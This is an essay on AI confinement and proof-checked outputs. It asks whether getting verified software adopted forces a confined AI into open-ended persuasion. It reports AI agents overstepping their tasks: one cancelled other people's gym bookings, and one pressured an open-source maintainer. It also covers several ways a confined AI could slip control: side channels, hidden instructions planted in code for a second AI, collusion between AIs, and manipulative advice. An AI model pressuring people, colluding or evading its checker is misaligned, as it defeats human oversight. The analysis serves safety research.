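Project Glasswing is an early test of the other half of Omohundro's argument. Companies have responded to the prospect of stronger attackers by fixing their own code faster, as he would expect. Open-source volunteers received many more reports but had no more time to deal with them. A greater threat gives people a reason to act but doesn't by itself provide the staff they need. Omohundro himself says the transition may involve "great hardship and loss of life".

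Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect adoption to stay slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. They argue that the speed at which people and institutions change limits this last stage, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite electric power, which brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

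Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the use of AI itself, but a company that wants to use seL4 is in a similar position to the factory owners because it must redesign its system. Mozilla didn't have to redesign anything to use HACL*'s Curve25519. Past adoption rates are probably still a fair guide where adoption requires reorganisation or thousands of separate decisions. They are much less useful for predicting the adoption of a component that lacks only a proof and that engineers could install quickly.

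### Where a few companies could decide

Some of the software that matters most for AI risk has very few owners. A company that develops advanced AI decides what runs on the servers that hold its models, how its staff log in to them, and what separates its AI agents from the rest of its network. It can change any of this without its competitors' consent, and its own engineers can make the changes.

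Microsoft has already made a comparable decision for Azure, its cloud service. Customers run programs in virtual machines on shared computers, and a hostile customer could try to attack the host computer by sending malformed network messages. An untrusted AI in a virtual machine poses much the same threat. EverParse, another product of Project Everest, generates verified code from a description of a message format, and that code rejects malformed messages. According to Ahman and colleagues, code generated this way has checked the outer headers of every message entering or leaving Azure's virtual network since 2021.

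One company could make that decision for all of Azure, but carrying it out took considerable work. The researchers worked closely with Windows engineers to design a new language for describing the message formats. Ahman and colleagues credit their successes largely to their willingness to work closely with product teams and to employers who supported risky projects for several years. An AI that only writes proofs would not replace that cooperation with product teams.

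The software that isolates virtual machines is another good target for verification. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list was in Firecracker, a program that runs untrusted code in small virtual machines. The flaw could have let that code cause out-of-bounds memory writes on the host computer. An AI developer could contain its agents better by running them in a verified program of this kind, without asking anyone else to change.

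Remote login is a third candidate. OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, already includes code from libcrux, according to Ho and colleagues. The small group that maintains OpenSSH can choose verified code for a very large number of machines, including those of AI developers. Given Kobeissi's criticisms of libcrux, those maintainers also need to examine what the proofs cover.

Even a few deciders can be too many if the danger comes from the weakest one. If six companies held equally dangerous models, instead of the twenty sites in the earlier example, the chance that all of them were secure would rise from 36% to 0.95⁶, or about 74%, leaving about one chance in four that a thief could find an unprotected copy. If one of the six published its model for anyone to download, securing the other five companies' servers would no longer keep that capability out of dangerous hands.

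The software on those servers is also far too large to verify all at once. It includes a mainstream operating system and the drivers for AI chips, so a developer would have to start with small parts at the boundary, as Microsoft did. An attacker might still get in through the rest. The developer may also refuse to install verified software. If one hospital turns down a verified product, other hospitals can still buy it, but if an AI company decides that new security software would delay its next model too much, nobody else can install it on that company's servers.

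## What makes an action open-ended, and which adoption tasks are

If an AI company decides not to install verified software, other people can try to persuade it or ask a government to compel it. A proof checker cannot check that kind of work. But adoption also includes tasks such as comparing a new program with the old one and sending a repair to a maintainer, and a confined AI could do some of these with very little extra freedom. How far adoption conflicts with confinement therefore depends on which adoption tasks require *open-ended action*.

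### Four marks of open-ended action

An action is more open-ended the more it has of these four features:

- Unclear success: nobody can fully state in advance what would count as success.
- Free means: whoever does the work decides how to do it.
- Effects through people: the result depends on what other people come to believe and choose.
- Long revision: the plan keeps changing over months or years.

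One test of whether success is clear is whether the person who set the task would be happy with every result that passes the agreed check. Proving a fixed theorem meets this test, but getting a minister to sign a regulation doesn't, because someone could also get the signature with a bribe or a lie.

*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an AI agent that booked someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The booking passed the obvious check, but the user had presumably not thought to rule out this method. That omission was harmful because the agent could choose its own method, whereas an agent that could only press the booking button would have failed without hurting anyone.

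Each of the four features can occur almost alone. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a good translation of a repair manual, but the translator just turns one text into another and stops. An AI looking for a proof can try any method it likes, but its only output is the proof. An automatic deadline reminder works by influencing people's choices, but a person fixed its wording years ago. A program that keeps a reservoir between two levels may revise its plans for decades, although its goal is clear.

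Actions can be more or less open-ended. Getting one maintainer's approval takes less influence over people than winning a vote in parliament. The wording of an order also matters, because an order to convert as many hospitals as possible has no endpoint, while one to convert forty named hospitals by June does. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* recommends giving an AI only tasks that it can complete with limited effort and gains nothing by pursuing further.

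### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Agency (choosing actions to reach a goal) is not enough to make a task open-ended. The copies of Claude that moved Bun to Rust had plenty of agency, but a fixed set of tests checked most of their work. Contact with the world isn't enough either, since a factory robot that welds the same joint all day acts on the world without choosing what to do.

Software can also affect the world a great deal without being an agent. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of Google Maps, which only suggests routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

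The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides powerful AIs by how they take instructions. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of his book, explains that his types include the question-answering oracle and the order-following genie from Yudkowsky's dialogue, and the *sovereign*, which acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. A genie waits for a new command after carrying out each one, but genies and sovereigns differ little, and each type could more or less do the work of the others. Grace points out that even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

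Bostrom's types describe the system, while the four marks describe the job. An oracle that advises someone on how to win over a minister helps with an open-ended job, even though it produces only text. Painting one car pink is a bounded job, even when a genie does it by acting in the physical world. A promise that an AI will "only answer questions" therefore doesn't limit what people use the answers for.

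Grace suggests comparing the types by how strongly the AI pursues goals and how much say people keep in what it does. Keeping that say takes time. A daily check on an AI that does a lot between checks may take very little, but if people had to understand every decision, the work could become extremely slow.

A genie could describe its plan before carrying it out, but Grace doubts that this helps much when the AI misunderstands what its users value. The AI has to summarise, and it doesn't know which details would upset them. Its summary of a plan to persuade a ministry might list every meeting and letter but leave out that one letter would mislead an official.

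### Seven adoption tasks

The table's ratings of the seven tasks are judgements, not measurements. The tasks are ordered only roughly from least to most open-ended. For example, choosing which systems to convert depends less on persuading people than answering a maintainer's objections does.

| Task | Unclear success | Free means | Effects through people | Long revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that a port matches the original | Low | High, but only inside the computer | None | None |
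| Submit a patch | Low | Low | One decision | None |
| Answer a maintainer's objections | Medium | Medium | One decision | Days or weeks |
| Choose which systems to convert first | Medium | Low | Through those who take the advice | Occasional updates |
| Draft a regulation | High | Medium | High | Months |
| Persuade a ministry | High | High | High | Months or years |
| Negotiate between states | High | High | High, on every side | Years |

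To prove that a ported program is equivalent to the original, the AI must show that new(x) = old(x) for every input x. People first have to decide what counts as the program's output and whether running time matters. The checker can then verify the proof without further decisions from them.

Sending the patch brings the AI's work into contact with the outside world but gives the AI hardly any more freedom. A person or a short script can send it with a standard note that names the theorem and explains how to run the checker. The AI doesn't have to argue with the maintainer, who still decides whether to accept the patch.

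That changes when the maintainer objects. If the maintainer worries that the new code will be slow on old processors, somebody can measure its speed. If the maintainer asks who will repair the proof after the next change to the code, a person or an organisation has to promise to do it. And if the maintainer just doesn't trust generated code, there may be nothing to measure or promise.

An AI that submits a patch could aim either to inform the maintainer well or to get the patch accepted, and aiming for acceptance gives it a reason to pressure the maintainer. In a 2026 cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent pressured a real open-source maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

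Choosing which systems to convert first is partly a mathematical problem. Suppose a hospital group has $10 million, and consider these invented figures:

| System | Cost of conversion | Incidents prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | $6 million | 9 |
| Patient records | $5 million | 7 |
| Scheduling | $5 million | 6 |

The pharmacy system prevents the most incidents per dollar, but converting it leaves too little money for either of the others. Converting records and scheduling together costs exactly $10 million and prevents 13 incidents. A confined AI can prove that no other affordable choice prevents more. But if converting the scheduling system would prevent only one incident, the pair would prevent 8 and the pharmacy system 9, so the pharmacy system would be the better choice. The proof's conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and people also have to decide whether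 a wrong prescription should count the same as a missed appointment.

An AI drafting a regulation can check that the clauses agree with one another and with existing law, but whether the regulation works depends on how companies respond. The EU's rule against selling products with known vulnerabilities would pass any check of its grammar and logic, yet it gives companies a reason not to look for vulnerabilities. Lawmakers can at least read the whole draft before it takes effect.

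Nobody can inspect a campaign to persuade a ministry in the same way, because most of its steps are decided after it starts. The campaigner has to find out who matters and what worries them, choose what to tell each of them, and start again after an election.

Negotiation between states is harder still because the other side is also planning. An AI could take two written lists of demands and find every treaty text that satisfies both. But each state has a reason to overstate its demands, and it may not know what it is willing to accept until the talks are under way.

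### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks even very large tasks don't need a single AI with a large goal. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes dividing them among many AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

His main example is engineering design. One service discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the conversation into a formal specification. Others generate possible designs, simulate them and score the results. A shared library stores useful designs. None of these services is meant to improve itself or change the world at large, and any effort spent on either would make it less efficient at its own task.

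Drexler also applies this to medicine. Some researchers had worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that curing cancer involves many different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money, treating patients and regulating the work. AI could take over many of these jobs separately. Law and ethics already require human oversight of treatment and of experiments on living subjects, so a system that avoided oversight wouldn't be doing the job.

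Adoption work divides in much the same way. One service can list the differences between an old program and a new one, another can write tests, a third can prove the two programs equivalent, and a fourth can explain the result in plain language. A person then reads the explanation, talks to the maintainer and decides what to ask for next.

Whether dividing a task into bounded services keeps the AI's work bounded depends on who coordinates them. An AI that chooses the subtasks, judges the results and changes the plan has an open-ended job, even if every service it uses is bounded. Drexler wrote before one general-purpose model could translate, write code and give advice. With such a model, dividing the work means restricting what each copy can see and do, and removing those restrictions is easier than adding a missing ability.

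For advice, Drexler has a neat way to remove the reason to manipulate. Let p be the chance that the client follows the advice and V the value of the result if they do. An adviser scored on actual results tries to maximise

p × V,

assuming that nothing happens if the client refuses. Suppose V is 10, an honest explanation has a 50% chance of convincing the client, and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance (all invented figures). Honesty scores 5 and exaggeration scores 9. Drexler would score the adviser on the result *given* that the client follows the advice. Both explanations then score 10, so exaggeration gains nothing. It also loses nothing, so somebody should still check the explanation for honesty.

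This works well for choosing which systems to convert and for drafting a regulation, where people want good options and can decide for themselves. It can't work for persuading a ministry, because the whole purpose of persuasion is to raise p. An AI could still help under Drexler's rule by advising the people who do the persuading, but its advice would be about how to influence somebody else.

Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep making the major decisions themselves. Missile defence or financial trading may require decisions faster than a person can make them, but strategy seldom does. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options and let people choose. On this view, a state could use AI throughout a negotiation without making it a negotiator.

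His argument that human oversight need not slow progress applies to basic AI research, where people can set goals and monitor results from outside the main loop. He says that applications with direct effects on the world will often need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. Most adoption work is of this kind, so dividing it into services may make it safer without making it much faster.

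### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern accepts that *tool AIs*, which only give answers, might be safer than *agent AIs*, which act, but expects people to prefer agents because they are more useful and become more intelligent.

The first reason is that people are slow. Speeding up the rest of a process helps little if the slow human part remains, just as instant proofs help little if adoption is slow. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for example, even an instant AI only doubles the system's speed. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as AI gets faster.

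People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves but later mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as a wrong click.

Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions helps an AI learn and think. A medical trial that can stop early may need only a fraction as many patients as one whose size is fixed in advance. Similarly, an AI can do better if it chooses which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by choosing not to act.

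Much of this is compatible with confinement. An AI that chooses the next lemma to try, or decides to spend more time on a hard proof, is acting only inside the computer. Gwern's list of useful actions includes many of this kind. But a confined AI can't experiment on the outside world, for instance by sending ten versions of a letter to ten ministries and learning which one works. Confinement therefore probably reduces an AI's skill at proofs only a little, but greatly limits what it can learn about persuasion.

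A tool might even recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical in which someone asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and often the most capable, so the best plan may well be to let it act. In the hospital example, the most effective plan for converting every system might start with giving the AI access to all of them.

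Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the switch to agents, but expects the pressure to switch to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

On adoption tasks, though, this pressure affects some people more than others. A company can replace its lobbyists with an AI, but it can't replace the minister, because it wants the minister's consent. If the ministry's deliberation takes up most of the time, doing the company's work instantly would save little. Large savings would have to come from shortening the deliberation, so an agent told to save time would have a strong reason to pressure the officials.

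Drexler's account seems more convincing for the first two tasks, where people can fix the result and the AI gains little from acting outside the computer. Gwern's is stronger for answering objections, since a company with thousands of patches to place would soon tire of having a person approve every reply. For treaties, governments have the time and the motive to keep control, as Drexler expects. It is less clear which account fits persuading a ministry. Drexler warns that competition may favour AI systems whose advice is appealing rather than good, much as it favours false news stories that attract attention.

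### How well AI persuades

AI is already very good at persuading people in text conversations, which gives people more reason to hand it the more social tasks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal for the UK on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either a human or an AI, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points human persuaders shifted ratings on average, compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI systems shifted them.

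| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In a comparison within each experiment, the practice cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

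The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its average message had 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader made things up.

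In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

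Among adoption tasks, answering a maintainer's objections is the closest match, since those discussions also take place in writing, often between strangers. A maintainer has some protection the participants lacked, because anyone can run a proof checker or time a program. But claims that the new code will be easy to maintain are much harder to test, and making many of them quickly could persuade a maintainer even if they were false.

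People might also hold the conversation themselves and let the AI supply the material. The experiments prevented this by disabling copy and paste, which the researchers acknowledge may have slowed the human persuaders. A person who could paste in prepared answers might close much of the gap, but would first have to spend time checking them.

A ministry is further from what the experiments tested. Each conversation had a fixed topic, at most ten turns and a score at the end, so it depended on influencing people but not on a long, changing plan. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, whereas officials have colleagues, budgets and other advisers. If the effect of one conversation mostly fades within ten months and a decision takes two years, an AI would have to talk to officials repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain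 the effect or increase it.

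## Does adoption bring open-ended action back? The argument premise by premise

Verified software might come into use sooner if an AI could do the persuading, which is exactly what confinement forbids. Critics of confinement can build an argument on this:

1. Confinement is safe because a checker examines every output and the AI has no other channel to the world.
2. No output of a confined AI is decisive unless enough of the right parties adopt it.
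3. Winning that adoption takes open-ended action.
4. People without open-ended help from an AI can't win it in time.
5. So either an AI acts open-endedly or the output isn't decisive.

### Why the conclusion follows

Suppose some verified artifact is decisive. Then enough of the right parties adopted it early enough to matter (premise 2), and somebody acted open-endedly to win them over (premise 3). People working without open-ended AI help couldn't have done this (premise 4), so an AI acted open-endedly. So if no AI acts open-endedly, the artifact isn't decisive. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

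The derivation does not use premise 1, which only explains why the conclusion would be a problem. People trust a confined AI because a checker can verify its output, and no checker can verify a campaign to persuade a ministry.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Few people would deny that software has to be used to do any good, or that somebody usually has to talk to the users. Without premise 4, those two points show only that somebody acts open-endedly, who could be a diplomat or a sales engineer.

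In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Someone who is 95% sure of premise 2, 90% sure of premise 3 and 60% sure of premise 4 (invented figures) has doubts totaling 55 points, so they should be at least 45% sure of the conclusion. Becoming certain of premises 2 and 3 would raise that minimum only to 60%, while becoming certain of premise 4 alone would raise it to 85%.

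The premises also cover every possible output of a confined AI, so a single decisive artifact that people could get adopted in time would refute the general conclusion, even if the argument held for many others.

### Someone must act, or an AI must act

Premises 2 and 3 alone imply that someone must act open-endedly, but not that an AI must. This doesn't threaten confinement, because people can do the selling, lobbying and negotiating, as they did long before AI. Drexler makes the same distinction in *The Open Agency Model*. He wants people to deploy systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He says this doesn't require an AI that dominates the world, but it may require human coordination that is hard to achieve.

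A claim between these two is that people will feel pressure to let an AI do the work. This requires only that the AI be faster or cheaper, which seems likely for written persuasion. A company policy or a law can survive this pressure, but confinement protects people only as long as those in charge keep to it. The pressure is a good reason to make confinement hard to undo, but it doesn't show that confinement can't work.

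Only the claim that an AI *must* act open-endedly brings back exactly what confinement excluded, and it needs premise 4.

Even if people will probably fail without the AI's help, releasing it may be the worse choice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people alone have a 20% chance of getting an artifact adopted in time. An AI acting freely would raise this to 50%, but with probability r it would cause a catastrophe itself. If a catastrophe is certain without adoption, people avoid one with probability 0.2 if the AI stays confined and 0.5 × (1 − r) if it is released. Releasing the AI is then better if r is below 60% and worse if r is above that.

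Now suppose that failure to adopt leads to a catastrophe only one time in five. Confinement then gives people a chance of

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84,

and releasing the AI gives them

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) × (1 − r) = 0.9 × (1 − r).

Releasing it is better only if r is below about 7%. Much of the disagreement about confinement may depend on how likely people think a catastrophe is if nobody does anything drastic. Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain, so he says in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

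### How far the checker protects people

Tegmark and Omohundro support premise 1 by pointing out that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. But as we saw with the provability oracle, an AI that hands over a whole program still chooses everything the specification leaves open.

Not all supporters of confinement claim it would hold against any AI. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes a protocol in which an AI can affect the world only through code it has proved correct, but acknowledges that an arbitrarily powerful AI could probably still get out through side channels. The proposal is a bet that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. In the meantime, people could use the proofs to strengthen their defences.

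The post also says that specifications work well for *pure functions*, such as ciphers, which turn an input into an output and do nothing else. It says good specifications are a long way off for programs that act on their surroundings, such as one that negotiates with suppliers.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a family of proposals that work much like Dalrymple's gatekeeper. She intends them for AI systems that may no longer be safe to talk to because they could understand and exploit human psychology.

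On these accounts, confinement is most useful for AI that is too dangerous to talk to but not yet able to break out. Persuading a ministry is therefore close to the worst task to give such an AI. If premises 3 and 4 are true, confinement rules out AI help where people most need it.

### Contributions that add up

Advocates of proofs generally grant that adoption matters. Max von Hippel, who co-founded a company that turns informal requirements into formal ones, wants to confine AI by making it prove that its software behaves as intended. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he admits that this approach costs more than having no safety system, so somebody has to persuade the companies that run AI models to adopt it. If a model is free to download, somebody has to persuade its users as well.

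The objection to premise 2 is that it sets the wrong standard. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks well-aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single pivotal act, for example by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating convincingly how dangerous a badly aligned AI would be.

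Several measures can together reduce a risk substantially even if none is decisive alone. If each of ten measures removes 7% of the risk that the others leave, together they reduce it to 0.93¹⁰, or about 48% of its original level. If each measure has only an even chance of being adopted, independently of the others, the expected remaining risk is 0.965¹⁰, or about 70%, but people would still get some protection in nearly every case. A single decisive artifact with the same chance of adoption would leave them with none half the time.

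Several writers value verified artifacts in this way. Ammann wants a portfolio of safety methods so that some protection is available whenever dangerous AI arrives, and she expects proofs to help secure critical infrastructure even if the full scheme never works. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* adds that the danger of an escaped AI could justify stronger protection for the power grid than the threat from ordinary hackers would. Sarma (2017) describes mathematical oracles as components that a larger AI system could consult, and treats today's computer algebra programs as primitive examples.

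Contributions like these would probably fail Arbital's test for a pivotal act, because the outcome wouldn't be different in kind without them. Decent ciphers already exist, for example, without a verified one. In one example that passes, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. It passes partly because there would otherwise be no such researchers.

The 7% in the calculation is also an assumption. If dangerous AI can get around all ten measures in the same way, their benefits don't multiply, and the tenth may add nothing. Contributions can also have side effects. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* warns that if people learned how much a proof-only AI could do, they would probably invest more in making AI powerful.

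Dropping the demand for a decisive contribution is a reasonable way out of the argument, but it means giving up the claim that confinement could be the main plan for surviving advanced AI. Dalrymple, at least, originally wanted a decisive contribution. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he asked how to build an AI system that helps people "ethically end the acute risk period", the years in which one badly aligned AI could cause a global catastrophe.

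### Adoption that takes little persuasion

The amount of open-ended action needed for adoption depends on the artifact, which a confined AI can change. Getting verified code into Firefox took little persuasion because the code was faster than the old code, gave the same answers and fitted the same interface. If people put these properties in the specification, an AI can work on all of them inside the computer and so reduce the persuasion needed without persuading anyone itself.

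This has limits. No improvement to a program will settle who pays for a migration or which country's inspectors may enter a data centre.

A more ambitious objection to premise 3 is that the checker could cover social action too. Tegmark and Omohundro say that formal systems can precisely model social systems as well as physical and digital ones. If so, an AI could prove in advance that its campaign to win over a ministry would deceive nobody, so the campaign would count as a checked output.

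Ammann explains how a proof can be reliable without a perfect model of the world. The model has to be *sound*, meaning that every claim in it is true, but it can leave out a great deal. A model of an engine might specify only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature at any moment. If the engine is safe at every temperature below 50, that is enough to prove it safe.

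A reader asks in the comments under Ammann's post how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI mustn't exploit it. A model of an official can easily be sound if it predicts only that, after reading a letter, the official will approve the regulation, reject it or put off the decision. That prediction holds for honest and manipulative letters alike, so it can't support a proof that a particular letter is safe. To tell them apart, the model would have to represent what the letter leads the official to believe, and whether those beliefs are fair. For now, premise 3 seems right about ministries and treaties, though it overstates what it takes to replace a small piece of code.

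### Whether people have enough time

Yudkowsky gives the most developed case for premise 4. In his view, about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. As hardware and algorithms improve, weaker and weaker groups will also gain this ability. If all the big developers agree to hold back, they will only delay this, unless all progress in computer hardware and software stops worldwide. He concludes that anyone who wants to prevent the catastrophe has between six months and a few years to do so.

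He also argues from the fact that nobody has solved the problem yet. People can't solve it now because others of roughly equal power oppose them. If they need an AI at all, he says, they need it to do something they couldn't have worked out themselves.

This premise is weaker than it looks when applied to adoption, because no perfectly verified data-centre system has existed for people to adopt. A confined AI could supply one, and people could then use ordinary methods to spread it. Past failures to agree on AI safety are evidence about how hard those methods are, but not that such a system would make no difference.

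Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to give up on politics. In many of Yudkowsky's proposed acts, an AI company gains overwhelming power and uses it to enforce a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objects that governments would rightly see such a company as a threat to their existence. He says that preferring this route to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about the details of the policy situation. He agrees that success by ordinary means would be historically unusual, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

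Christiano isn't very hopeful either. He describes persuading the world not to build powerful AI as a hard problem, and says governments have often failed to solve problems like it, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would meet a challenge like this at about even, and the response to COVID made him more pessimistic.

Critch's *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for sharing the work among many institutions, which is closer to Christiano's position. It also argues that a single company preparing to act alone would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. A reader replies that a cautious AI developer will already be slower than its competitors, so any extra step could make it too late. The reader also distinguishes an action that is unlikely to *cause* a bad outcome from one that is unlikely to be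 *followed* by one. Slow persuasion may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe but still fail to prevent one that somebody else causes.

Slow adoption could also delay the danger. If dangerous uses of AI have to pass through the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in *AI as Normal Technology*, people have more time than the pace of research suggests.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. This matters for premise 4 because one reckless company may be enough to create a danger, while protection against it may require all the others to adopt a defense. Slow average adoption across the economy would then not be reassuring, since the fastest adopter could create the danger before the slowest had put the defense in place.

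Whoever is right, people can gain time by starting on adoption before the artifact exists, for instance by agreeing on specifications and writing purchasing rules. Premise 4 is more likely to be true if they wait.

### Checkable help, strategic advice and a second AI

Premise 4 concerns people who work without *open-ended* AI help, but a confined AI could still help them in many ways and shorten the campaign without running it. It can prove that a new program matches the old one, write the tests an auditor asks for, or use people's estimates to find the best order of conversion. If a regulator asks whether a program can ever send unencrypted data, the AI can answer with a proof.

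People would probably most like advice on what to do next, which is much harder to confine. If people write ten plans and ask the AI to pick one, its answer carries about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). If it instead writes a 500-word memo, choosing each word from only 1,000, the memo can carry about 5,000 bits, which leaves plenty of room for manipulation. Even the 3.3-bit answer isn't safe in the way a proof is, because, as with Alice's question about two policies, nobody can check whether the AI picked the best plan or the one that suits its own goals.

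Christiano would say that this is too gloomy, because in nearly every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. An experienced lobbyist may see at once that a proposed plan is good, even if she would never have thought of it. Yudkowsky denies that people can vet a plan like this in advance. Christiano seems right about familiar kinds of plan from an AI that isn't trying to deceive. But confinement is meant for an AI that may be trying to deceive, and an expert's approval of that AI's plan is weak evidence that the plan is good.

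People could instead have the confined AI write the proofs and a weaker AI, which they understand better, draft letters and talk to maintainers. AI systems in 2026 already persuade better than professional canvassers in written conversations, so the second AI wouldn't have to be especially powerful.

A weak AI would still need its own safety case, because the checker wouldn't cover anything it did. The agent that pressured a maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's test was weak compared with the AI that Yudkowsky fears, and it still did something nobody wanted. A weak AI can probably do less damage, and people can test it more thoroughly beforehand. But testing would have to show that it stays honest over months of contact with officials, which is far harder than showing that a cipher is correct.

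The second AI could also open a new channel for the confined AI. To explain a verified program to a maintainer, the second AI has to read the program, which the confined AI wrote. Hidden instructions in a comment or a variable name might influence it even if the proof is valid. People could prevent this by showing the second AI only the specification and the checker's verdict, but then it couldn't answer many of the maintainer's questions.

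Yudkowsky's deeper worry about using one AI to check another is that the two could collude. He imagines an AI that secretly wants to make staples submitting designs to a checker that secretly wants to make paperclips. The first AI could commit itself to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its design. This works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which he says human-level intelligences couldn't do. So by his account, a weak checker is unlikely to make this kind of bargain, though the stronger AI could still fool it.

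### Does the argument prove too much?

The argument might count against research that nobody wants to give up, such as alignment research, as much as it does against confinement. Suppose human researchers, without using AI, find a reliable way to give AI the goals we intend. Their method does nothing until AI companies adopt it. Persuading them takes open-ended action, and if people can't do that in time, either an AI must do it or the research isn't decisive.

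The companies might well refuse. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger points out that each developer has too little reason to pay for safety, because it is expensive and everyone shares the benefit. A developer that spends an extra year making its AI safe bears the whole delay, while the risk of extinction falls for everyone. Krueger says alignment alone doesn't solve these problems.

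So the need for adoption isn't a problem unique to confinement. But Yudkowsky can accept this without giving up the argument. He thinks safety research is decisive only if it leads to an AI that can safely do something enormous, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he offers to show how much power is required, not as a recommendation. Only the developer of such an AI would have to adopt the safety method.

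The plan to build an aligned AI that acts freely also includes open-ended action from the start, so it still holds if its makers learn that such action is necessary. The same conclusion would remove the reason for trusting a confined AI, which is that it doesn't act open-endedly. Confinement also gives up the help with adoption that an AI people could safely release would provide.

That comparison assumes somebody has built an AI that is safe to release. Nobody should expect a confined AI with unknown goals to do as well as a safe one, but the alternative today is to release an AI that may not be safe. People who use proofs from a confined AI face roughly the same adoption problem as people who do safety research without AI, and they have better artifacts to offer. The need for adoption is a reason to expect less from both approaches, but not to give up confinement in favor of research without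 AI.

### A verified cryptographic library

Suppose a confined AI delivers a library of ciphers and signature methods, with proofs that each one follows its published standard and doesn't misuse memory. People wrote the specifications, and a checker has accepted every proof.

Premise 2 holds in a simple sense, since the library protects no one until it is installed. Premise 3 is only partly true. A few maintainers have to agree, and answering their questions takes some judgement and tact, but far less than a political campaign would.

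Premise 4 is false here. People got HACL\*'s first algorithm into Firefox within months without any AI to argue for it. A persuasive AI could have saved at most those few months. Some adopters will take years, as Python did, but a company worried about its own servers can install the library as soon as it wants.

Yet the library isn't decisive. Suppose that theft of AI models accounts for 20% of the total risk from advanced AI, and that one theft in twenty would depend on a flaw that the library's proofs exclude. Both figures are invented, and the second is probably generous. Even if every AI company installed the library, it would remove

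0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or 1% of the risk. The argument's conclusion is therefore true of the library, because the library isn't decisive, but adoption has nothing to do with it. Sending an AI out to promote the library would add danger for the sake of the last part of that 1%.

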